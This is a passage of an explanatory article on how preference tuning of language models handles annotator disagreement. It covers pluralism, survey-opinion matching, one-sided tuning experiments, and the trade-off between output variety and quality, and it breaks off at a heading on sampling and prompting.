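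A model made for one group will nearly always serve that group better than a shared model does, however the developer trains the shared one. If the system doesn't know who is asking, no single distribution of answers can be best for both coffee drinkers and tea drinkers. So when a shared model does worse than group-specific models, part of the shortfall comes from using one model for everyone. A better treatment of disagreement could divide that part differently among the groups but not remove it.

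The paper's first experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than it appears. It used film reviews and two groups, a majority that preferred positive reviews and didn't care about length, and a minority that preferred short reviews and didn't care about tone. After tuning on a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that didn't reflect the minority's preference for short ones. But a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups. Because the majority was indifferent to length, an accurate pooled reward should still have favoured shorter reviews slightly. The experiment therefore shows that a single reward can neglect a minority even when serving it wouldn't make the majority worse off, but not that this neglect was unavoidable.

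*Diverging Preferences* notes that this and similar work relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers chose. Simulation makes the mechanism easy to see but gives little evidence of how often real annotators form such groups.

### When one reward is enough

If disagreement is mostly error, a single reward has a clear advantage. Suppose one of two answers is better and each annotator recognises it 60% of the time. A model that reproduced the annotators' split would give the worse answer 40% of the time. Turning that split into a near-certain preference for the better answer would remove almost all of those mistakes. Chua and colleagues criticise the use of single rewards for contested questions, but accept that single rewards are reasonable when disagreement reflects noise or annotation errors.

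Slocum and colleagues similarly concede that noisy labels may be one reason quality eventually fell when they trained models to match the split among annotators more closely. When labels are noisy, giving the majority extra weight cancels out mistakes, as voting does. The paper cites the 37% disagreement rate in Anthropic's data, much of which other researchers attribute to noise, but that rate doesn't measure disagreement among the crowdworkers themselves.

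This defence needs many judgments. With five annotators who are each right 60% of the time, the majority picks the worse answer in about 32% of votes, and tuning on one such vote would make the model almost certain to give the worse answer. Errors cancel out more reliably when the reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons. They don't cancel out if most annotators make the same mistake, such as choosing a longer answer because it looks more thorough.

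Siththaranjan and colleagues model each person's value for a response as the population's average plus a personal deviation. They show that, under mild conditions, a reward fitted to pooled preferences ranks responses by their average value if the deviations are independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response. Random lapses of attention could meet both requirements. Lasting tastes often violate independence, because someone who values coffee more than average may also value tea less.

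The condition also fails if some responses divide people more than others. In a simulation, the researchers numbered the possible responses from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued a response at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the people valued a response at twice its number and the other half at zero, so the average value still equalled the number. A response at 0.79 wins about 89% of its comparisons, and one at 0.9 wins only half. The fitted reward closely followed these win rates, so it ranked a response people agreed on above a divisive one with a higher average value.

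Disagreement matters less when preferences are weak. If 60% of people slightly prefer coffee and the rest like tea only slightly more, a model that always suggests coffee does the minority little harm. The tea drinkers lose more if they can't drink coffee at all, but the vote is still 60 to 40 and the model's answers are just as concentrated.

Counting how strongly people feel would help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but it would also give more influence to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The Borda count limits that influence because each person's verdict counts the same however strongly they hold it.

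## Do minority views disappear from the tuned model?

Tuned models usually concentrate their survey answers on fewer options than base models do. When researchers trained models to favour one side of a disagreement, the other side almost vanished from the models' multiple-choice answers. Longer answers preserve more of the range of views, because a single response can describe several. No experiment has yet traced real annotators' dissenting judgments through to a tuned model's answers, so the claim that preference tuning erases minority views is still partly an inference.

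### Three ways to represent several views

Slocum and colleagues predict that tea almost vanishes from the tuned model's answers when annotators split 80/20 between coffee and tea and the KL penalty is weak. Whether the tea drinkers' view has disappeared depends on what it means for a model to represent a view. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three kinds of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

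A model has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as a given population does, which here means coffee 80% of the time and tea 20%. It has *steerable pluralism* if it faithfully adopts a perspective when a prompt asks for it, so a user who asks for a tea drinker's opinion gets one. It has *Overton pluralism* if it presents all the reasonable answers, for example by explaining in one response why some people choose coffee and others tea. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

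A model can have one kind of pluralism and lack another. A model that explains both drinks even-handedly in every response has Overton pluralism but not distributional pluralism, because its responses all take the same stance while the population is split 80/20. A model that always recommends coffee but argues well for tea on request has only steerable pluralism.

Sorensen and colleagues also discuss the difficulties of each kind of pluralism. Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose the population, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Steering by broad group labels can produce stereotypes. Overton pluralism needs long answers and a decision about which views are reasonable, and a poor decision makes weak positions look as credible as strong ones. Stating how much support each view has would help with that, but the language models of 2024 struggled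 to do so.

### Survey answers before and after tuning

Opinion surveys can directly test distributional pluralism because they record how real populations answer. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

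Many survey answers lie on a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so the comparison takes account of how far apart two answers are. For a question with N options, the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options. A model that always picks the second is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always picks the fourth scores 0. The table gives average scores for three OpenAI models.

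| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (no RLHF) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The RLHF model matched every one of these groups less well than the base model did, including liberals, the group it matched best. The score fell about twice as far for very conservative people as for liberals, so tuning shifted the model towards some groups only in relative terms.

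Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer option. To check whether that option was a popular one, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's real answers until nearly all the weight fell on the group's most common choice. On contentious topics, the model closely matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Such a model leaves out Republicans and also Democrats who disapproved of Biden.

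The theory of preference tuning predicts this pattern, but the comparison can't show that RLHF produced it. The model text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without RLHF, also matched all five groups less well than davinci did. Some of the difference may also come from pretraining, because text-davinci-003 is more closely related to another base model, code-davinci-002, than to davinci. AI21's tuned model barely differed from its untuned counterpart, scoring 0.804 for moderates against 0.810.

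Some views were already scarce before tuning. People aged 65 and over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services had low scores with all nine models, including the base models.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested steering with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They described the group in three ways and kept whichever description worked best for each question. Most models moved closer to the requested group, but by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that a model had matched worst were generally still matched less well than the others.

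Sorensen and colleagues extended the comparison to other models and countries, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. On questions from an international survey, the distance from American answers was 0.37 for the base version of Llama 2 13B and 0.53 for the tuned version. For Google's Gemma 7B, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26, so even the base models were further from Americans than the Japanese respondents were. The tuned versions had been through SFT as well as any preference tuning, so these figures reflect the whole tuning process.

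All these tests make a model choose one letter. Santurkar and colleagues set aside the option to refuse, which the models rarely chose, and they caution that multiple-choice results may not carry over to open conversation. A model that would normally explain both sides of an issue cannot do so with a single letter.

### Several views in one answer

When a model can write at length, tuning may lead it to include several views in one response instead of dropping some of them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. Both models answered every question five times, and GPT-4 labeled each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

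The base model mostly answered yes or no and averaged 37 words per response, while the chat model mostly presented both sides and averaged 412. The chat model's stances also varied less across the five samples. If the base model answers yes four times and no once, and the chat model explains both sides all five times, the entropy of the stances falls from 0.72 bits to zero. A measure of variety between samples would count this as a loss, even though every reader now sees the argument for "no" instead of one in five.

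Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. On 50 other open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each of five base responses was and how much of its information a chat response covered. Base responses with content missing from the chat response tended to be unhelpful. The researchers conclude that tuning mostly removes poor material and combines the rest.

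That conclusion is reasonable for general information but less certain for minority opinions. GPT-4 is itself a tuned assistant, so it may rate an unusual opinion as unhelpful for the same reasons that tuning removed it. The label "both" doesn't record how much space or credit each side receives, so a response that mentions a view only to dismiss it could still earn the label. For one of the questions, whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, presenting both sides is hardly an improvement. The comparison also covers all of Llama 2's tuning, not just preference tuning. When the researchers put a few example exchanges in the base model's prompt, its stances became more consistent without any training, so preference tuning isn't the only way to produce this change.

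Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think's SBERT distance was 78% lower than the base model's on prompts from PRISM, compared with an average of 62% lower across all 15 tasks. They think its two teacher models couldn't supply the range of perspectives that questions about values require.

"The city should cap rents" and "The city should not cap rents" are opposites, but their embeddings may be close together because they use nearly the same words about the same subject. A 78% loss of SBERT distance therefore doesn't mean that 78% of viewpoints have gone. Think's responses still contradicted one another on these prompts, though this could reflect either differing stances or inconsistency.

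Olmo 3 Instruct's NLI score on the same prompts fell below 1, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a loss of variety in stance. That may be right, but a model that gave a balanced account of both sides every time would also produce similar responses with few contradictions. Lake and colleagues found that kind of answer in Llama 2's chat model. Stance labels like those in their study would distinguish the two explanations.

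### Training a model towards one side

Studies of released models can't isolate the cause of a missing view, because the models' developers changed many things at once. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained models towards one side of a disagreement and measured what happened to the other.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. The questions cover six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism and tolerance of uncertainty versus a wish for structure. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each side of a dimension. One of them concerns a holiday, which a person could either schedule closely in advance or mostly improvise.

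For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of 12 runs per combination of model and settings. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its results show the effect of further one-sided tuning.

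The researchers measured three things on the test questions:

- *Default*: which side's answer the model favours when the prompt mentions no perspective.
- *Steerability*: whether the model picks each side's answer when told to answer from that side. A question counts only if the model does so for both sides.
- *Recognition*: whether the model can pick out the answer that matches a description of each side. Again, it must succeed for both.

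They also removed the answer options and asked the model to respond in its own words. A language model then rated the stance of the responses from 1 to 7. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 runs. In the last two rows, 4 is neutral and 7 is the strongest support for the trained side (default row) or the requested side (steering row).

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After extra training on recognition |
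|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steering, both sides averaged | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The change in the default is unsurprising, since every SFT example favoured the same side, but how far it spread is more informative. The models chose the trained side on 99% of questions about work and family, which they had not seen in training, and they leaned towards it in free text after training only on multiple-choice questions. Training seems to have changed how the models treat the underlying value, not just how they answer particular questions.

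### Majorities in the training labels

Those SFT runs had no dissenters. To simulate disagreement, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions, fitted a reward model to the resulting labels, and used it for RLHF on Llama 3.1. The table shows how often the tuned model's default answer was on the majority's side. (The study defines β the other way round, so these values are converted.)

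| Training labels | Strong penalty, β = 0.2 | Weak penalty, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 47% | 70% |

Under the weak penalty, it made no difference whether a quarter of the labels favored the minority's side. The default answer came from that side on only 7% of questions. The reward models help explain this. After training on 75/25 labels, they scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, including questions they had not seen. Each training question had only one label, so nobody was outvoted on any single question, but the reward models learned the general tendency to favor the majority's side and applied it across questions.

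When the labels were split 55/45, the minority's side supplied only 30% of the default answers. That figure is a share of the default answers, not the rate at which the model gave each minority answer. The 55/45 reward models were close to guessing on some dimensions, so they sometimes scored the minority's answer higher, and the tuned model may then have favoured that answer strongly.

The β of 0.001 was well below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1, but the rewards were small too. A reward model that fit a 75/25 split exactly would have a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10. The median gaps in these reward models ranged from 0.03 to 0.26, probably because each model was trained for only six or seven steps. In theory, a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 has the same effect as an exactly fitted gap at β = 0.011, which is within the usual range.

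These results support the prediction that tuning can magnify a majority, with some reservations. Randomly reversed labels resemble annotation errors more than the judgments of people with consistent values. A real minority might dissent mainly on certain topics, and a reward model could learn that pattern. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, and RLHF made the models less likely to answer with a letter. At β = 0.001, the two answer letters together received only 41% of the next-token probability on average in the unanimous runs, so the default often compares two responses that the model might not have given. The free-text results are still consistent with the prediction. In the runs with unanimous labels, the average default rose from 4.42 at β = 0.2 to 6.16 at β = 0.001.

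### Asking for the other side

A one-sided default does less harm if users can get another perspective by asking for it. After SFT, Llama 3.1 selected the opposing answer when asked on fewer than 1% of the multiple-choice questions. In free text, it could usually still argue for the side that training had opposed. When the prompt asked for that side, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of neutral.

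Dierking and colleagues asked whether steering failed because the model couldn't identify the requested answer or because it identified the answer and didn't give it. Recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed, so they favour the first explanation. But the recognition score of 11% is below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that had learned to choose the trained side's answer in any two-option question would score zero on both tests, whatever information it retained about the other side. The free-text results suggest that some of the apparent loss comes from a learned tendency of this kind.

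Further training on recognition questions alone raised steerability from 0.9% to 95%, so the one-sided training hadn't permanently removed the models' ability to follow the other side. Their default answers stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions on average, though in one of the 12 runs this dropped to 35%. The researchers acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task. After the extra training, some models also produced malformed free-text answers, which the ratings exclude.

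DPO gave a clearer case of a narrow default with steerability mostly intact. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every β from 0.05 to 2. Its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. When the labels are unanimous, as they were in these runs, a stronger penalty (a higher β) can't be relied on to keep the default balanced, but here it helped preserve the model's ability to answer from the other side.

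The RLHF results are less consistent. In multiple-choice tests, steerability declined faster under a weaker penalty, as with DPO. In free text, it declined at every β, and the lowest final rating was 4.31 at β = 0.1, compared with 5.38 at β = 0.001. Free-text steerability depended more on training length than on penalty strength.

The researchers repeated the SFT experiment with Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. Before training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of the political test questions. Training towards one group or the other moved the average default to 93% on the trained side and reduced steerability from 46% to 31%. Recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so on these questions at least, the loss of steerability can't be due to a loss of recognition.

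### Changing who the annotators are

Dierking and colleagues chose which side the labels would favour, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) based theirs on real people's ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, they recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, as did Black participants compared with White participants.

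The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and repeated this with seven starting models. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal annotators' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative annotators' ratings, and models trained on White annotators' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black annotators' ratings.

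The choice of annotators affects a tuned model, but these effects are small, and people within each group disagreed considerably. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scores may also favour some groups. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as liberal or White participants do, models trained on those participants' ratings will do better for that reason alone. Its scores agreed with expert judgements 85% of the time, so its error could be larger than the differences between groups.

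Ali and colleagues also trained models on differently processed versions of the toxicity ratings. Each response had ratings from more than one person, and 85% of the sets of ratings contained some disagreement.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
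| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which majority votes throw away. Keeping every rating worked best, but it also supplied about three times as many training examples as using one rating per response. Averaging did almost as well, even though it hides disagreement, because a response that two people rate 1 and 5 gets the same average as one that both rate 3. The results are at least as consistent with averaging removing random error as with minority opinions improving safety.

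The study also provides little evidence about whether minority views survive. It measured the toxicity and emotional awareness of one response per prompt, generated without random sampling, but did not measure the range of opinions a model expresses. A model trained on everyone's ratings could be less toxic and still give only one side of every contested question.

### The links between disagreement and lost views

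The argument that annotators' disagreement leads to lost views has several steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Choosing one winner discards responses that people accept | Measured on real judgements. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, it dropped 339 of 625 acceptances (54%). |
| A single reward doesn't flag disputed pairs | Measured with real annotators' labels in two datasets. |
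| Tuning turns a majority into a near-uniform default | Shown by Dierking and colleagues for multiple-choice questions with simulated disagreement. |
| One-sided tuning makes the other side harder to request | Shown by Dierking and colleagues, with a smaller loss in free text than in multiple-choice answers. |
| Different annotators produce different models | Shown by Ali and colleagues with real groups, for toxicity and emotional awareness. |
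| Outvoted annotators' views vanish from a released assistant | Inferred from the steps above and from survey comparisons. |

The last step is uncertain partly because a view can be missing without having been outvoted. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none aged 65 or older. If older people's views are missing because OpenAI hired hardly any older annotators, a better way of combining annotators' judgments would not restore those views.

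A direct test would need annotators who give the same opinions when asked again. Researchers would tune copies of one SFT model on preference labels, varying the share that comes from a known minority of annotators. They would then classify the stances in the models' long answers and check whether the minority's position still appears by default and on request.

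## When is less variety a loss, and when is it better quality?

Some of the variety that tuning removes is wrong answers, and losing those improves quality. On tasks with checkable answers, the share of the loss that remains when only correct answers are counted ranges from under 10% to over 80%. A tuned model can still produce more distinct usable outputs than its base model, because more of its outputs are usable. On contested questions, no test can separate bad answers from unpopular ones, so people have to debate whether a narrow default is acceptable.

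### Removed errors and real narrowing

Lake and colleagues concluded that tuning mostly discards poor material and combines the rest. Karouzos and colleagues tested a similar idea on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the SBERT distance between all 16 responses to a prompt, then between only the correct ones. If tuning removed only errors, it would not change the distance between correct responses.

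On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the distance between all responses fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.078 for the finished Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct responses it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061, so about 65% of the loss remains when incorrect responses are excluded. The table gives this share for each kind of task, first as the paper reports it and then as calculated from Instruct's scores.

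| Task | What counts as correct | Reported share | Instruct's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Meeting instructions that a program can check | 83% | 91% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | The right result | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | Passing the tests | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (programs) | Passing the tests | Under 10% | 10% |

Think's scores give 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP, so the reported 38% for MBPP probably understates the narrowing in the finished models.

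The HumanEval figure is also shaky because the base model solved so few problems. In 16 attempts at each of the 164 problems, it solved only 14%, or about 23, at least once. The comparison needs at least two correct programs per problem, so the base model's score covers at most 23 problems, probably easy ones, while the tuned models' scores cover nearly the whole set.

SBERT was also built for ordinary text. Karouzos and colleagues separately compared the structure of working programs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average difference on MBPP fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think, but on HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

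IFEval, by contrast, is too lenient. A response passes if it meets requirements such as a set format, even if it is dull or unhelpful. Some of the "correct" answers that tuning removed may have been bad, so the 83% figure probably overstates the harm. In general, a more lenient test makes more of the lost variety look like a loss of good answers.

The base model had little variety to lose in mathematics. Its correct answers to a GSM8K problem have a Vendi score of 1.7, meaning they are as varied as 1.7 completely different responses. On most of the six tasks, the finished models' correct answers score between 1.3 and 1.6.

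### Several attempts at one problem

Narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and combining them, as in majority voting, where the program takes the most common final answer. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80.4%, but raised Think's only from 93% to 93.4%. Think is still the better choice for this task, because a single answer from it is more accurate than the base model's vote.

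Think also had only seven points left to gain, so a fairer test compares models with similar scores on one attempt. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both scored about 49% on one attempt. Voting added 7 points for Think without reasoning and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct answers determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling. That can't be the whole mechanism, because a vote counts only final answers, so two correct solutions by different methods add the same two votes as two copies of one solution. Scattered errors help more directly. If a model is right on 40% of its attempts at every problem and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will nearly always win the vote. If it is instead always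 right on 40% of the problems and repeats the same wrong answer on each of the others, voting adds nothing. Variety among correct solutions may predict the gain only because it tends to occur alongside scattered errors.

Voting can even reduce accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, it lowered accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think and from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models converging on the misconception, which voting then selects as the most common answer. Tuning doesn't explain the drop, since the base model lost nearly as much as Think.

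### Counting only usable outputs

Shypula and colleagues counted only usable outputs. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that describe an input but let the model decide what to do with it, and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs are different if they return different results for at least one test input.

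Counting the distinct programs that run can reverse the usual verdict that tuning reduces variety. Suppose four of a base model's 32 programs run, and all four do different things. A tuned model produces 16 that run, and between them they do ten different things. The tuned model repeats itself more often among its valid programs, but it still supplies six more usable ideas than the base model.

For 100 story prompts, a language model rated each story's quality and how much pairs of stories overlapped. A pair's score is the product of the two qualities and the dissimilarity, so two stories with qualities of 0.9 and 0.5 and a dissimilarity of 0.4 score 0.18. The table shows scores out of 100 for the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and two Tülu 3 models built on it, with no examples in the prompt.

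| Model | Valid programs | Program variety, counting validity | Story quality | Story variety, ignoring quality | Story variety, counting quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12% | 16 | 32 | 70 | 10 |
| SFT | 35% | 29 | 59 | 60 | 20 |
| SFT and DPO | 37% | 32 | 89 | 31 | 18 |

The DPO model's stories are about half as varied as the SFT model's when the measure of variety ignores quality. When quality is included, the two models score nearly the same, and both score much higher than the base model.

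Across all their models, Shypula and colleagues report that preference-tuned models produce more diverse programs and stories than both SFT and base models once quality is taken into account. The result for programs is weaker than it looks, because the published scores appear to use a formula that also counts a pair as different when one program works and the other fails. The base model's score of 16 is higher than its 12% share of valid programs, which would be impossible if only pairs of valid programs counted. Under that formula, a model could score about 50 by writing the same working program in half its attempts and failing in the rest. Going from 12% to 37% valid would therefore raise the score even if the working programs were no more varied.

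Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs, the preference-tuned models' outputs were more repetitive than the SFT models' outputs. They argue that the increase in valid programs more than makes up for this. They may be right, but a count of distinct valid programs would be better evidence.

For stories, the individual scores don't match the paper's summary. In 12 comparisons between a Tülu model with DPO and its SFT version, the DPO model scored higher in six and lower in six, and the average difference was almost zero. Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistants scored below their base models in all six comparisons. On this evidence, DPO's gains in quality roughly offset its losses in variety, and tuning as a whole helped the Tülu models but not Meta's.

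The same issue affects the stories from Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues had a language model compare Think's stories with the base model's, and Think won 97% of the time despite losing 63% of its SBERT distance. On PRISM, the dataset that includes contested topics, Think won 94% of the time despite losing 78% of its SBERT distance. Each comparison used one response from each model, so the results didn't reflect how much Think's 16 stories resembled one another. Think is the better choice for someone who wants one story, but it might not be for a teacher who needs 30 different ones for a class.

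### What should vary, and where

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares model outputs with human writing of the same kind, and gives an example of reduced variety helping in one task and hurting in another. On easy competitive programming problems, models used a narrower range of algorithms than people did, but tended to produce correct and efficient code. On book reviews, the chat version of Llama 2 was positive about almost every book. Its average sentiment for a book was mostly above 0.85, where 1 is entirely positive, while real readers' averages for the same 742 books ranged from 0 to 1.

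Wu and colleagues suggest that a human preference for positive text had spread to outputs where there was no reason to be positive. They also see a risk in the programming result, because many companies using similar generated code may share the same security flaws, even though each program is a good solution by itself.

A developer needs to know what should vary in each kind of task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) propose eight task categories in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*.

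| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die | The number |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The strategy |
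| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view |

To see whether people recognise these differences, the researchers had 22 annotators judge 105 pairs of responses. One group of 11 used the categories, and the other marked whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. Language models given the categories had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the second group's verdicts, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. There were only 15 pairs per category, and the study left out mathematical problems because the annotators didn't have the training to judge them.

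Ignoring the categories can lead to wrong answers. When Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for variety produced about two different answers on average, at least one of which had to be wrong.

Dhingra's *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* instead sorts tasks by their aim: getting facts right, being useful to the person asking, representing society, or staying safe. This helps because one request can have several aims. A question about a vaccine calls for accuracy but may also involve values on which people differ.

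### Arguments over a consistent default

The hard cases are in the last row of the table, where annotators disagree and no test can show who is right. One argument for a single default answer is that amplifying the majority's preference filters out mistakes, as voting does, but this works only if most annotators can recognise the better answer. Voting made results worse on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer was wrong. Annotators also disagree for reasons other than error, including taste and how they interpret the question, and a majority vote doesn't correct anything when the difference is one of taste.

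Consistency is sometimes valuable in itself. If a model refuses to help build a weapon 99% of the time, a person who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. A model that complied in proportion to the minority of annotators who favored helping would be far worse. Consistency is also fair, since two people in the same position who ask about a tax deduction should get the same answer. Critics can also find faults more easily in a stable default than in one that changes from user to user.

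These are good reasons to treat similar cases the same way, but they don't establish what that treatment should be. A model that refuses every borderline request is as consistent as one that refuses none. Annotators often disagree about borderline requests, so a developer who wants consistency there still has to justify which ones the model refuses.

The main counterargument is that a single default hides a choice between legitimate views. Slocum and colleagues warn that a model that nearly always gives the majority's view may reinforce dominant narratives at the expense of minorities, especially as more people get their information from models. Wu and colleagues worry about students who form an opinion without ever seeing the arguments against it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* goes further, arguing that the loss of variety harms minorities, impoverishes everyone else and should be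 a central concern of AI safety. Diversity scores for model outputs can't test these claims about effects on society.

Part of the objection holds even if nobody's opinions change. When a model recommends one of several reasonable options, the choice reflects somebody's preferences, and the user can't tell whose. A newspaper editorial also takes a side, but readers know it's an editorial and can buy a different paper, whereas a user who switches to another assistant may well get a similar answer. A default can still be reasonable, but the developer should give a reason for it, and "most of our annotators preferred it" is a weak one if the annotators were a few dozen contractors.

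### Three prompts

Jain and colleagues use "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" as an example of a question with one correct answer. If 80% of annotators prefer "Mexico" and 20% prefer "Spain", the minority preference is clearly noise, because Spain is smaller than Mexico in both area and population. Less variety improves quality here, since nobody benefits from a model that answers "Spain" one time in five.

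But suppose the 20% prefer "Argentina". Mexico has the most people and Argentina has the most land, so the minority has read the question differently and answered it correctly. Always saying "Mexico" would hide the second reading, and saying "Argentina" to every fifth user would confuse people. The best response always mentions both countries.

For a creative prompt such as "Tell me a riddle", the argument that annotator disagreement is noise is weak, because a person who prefers the less popular of two good riddles hasn't made a mistake. Neither safety nor fairness requires everyone to get the same riddle. A user who asks once loses nothing if the model nearly always tells the same one, and may gain if it is good. People who ask again do lose something, as does anyone who reads a lot of model-written text.

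Less variety also needs little justification in riddles, but it needs more in stories, where a repeated choice can carry a social assumption. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, and it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* reports gender bias in the stories that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote for an open-ended prompt. A single story with a female nurse or a male engineer isn't a fault. The pattern appears only across many stories, so a reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect it.

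Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. If the rewards match those shares, the reference model gives the four answers equal probability, and β is 0.1, the optimal tuned model picks the minimum wage about 99.996% of the time.

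The argument that disagreement is noise mostly fails here. Some respondents may be wrong about the economics, but people also differ over work, fairness and the role of the state, and a 55% majority is poor evidence about either the economics or the values. The demand for consistency is reasonable if it means even-handedness, so that a user who sounds conservative and one who sounds liberal get equally accurate answers.

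Matching the survey shares, as Slocum and colleagues would prefer, varies the answers across users but does little for any one reader. One user in ten would be told only that lower taxes on the wealthy are the best remedy, with no sign that most people disagree. A response that sets out all four options, with the evidence and values behind each, can be the same for everyone and still leave the choice open. Somebody still has to select and weigh the options, but readers can see them and dispute the weighting. If the user insists on one recommendation, the response has to favor one option and should give the deciding reason.

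## How can training or prompting keep legitimate variation?

Several methods make a tuned model's answers more varied with little loss of quality, and a few also improve quality. They change how a program samples from the model, what training rewards, or how a reward model handles annotator disagreement. Extra variety doesn't necessarily bring back a minority's view, because most of these methods have no target for how often that view should appear, and somebody has to choose one.

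### Sampling and prompting

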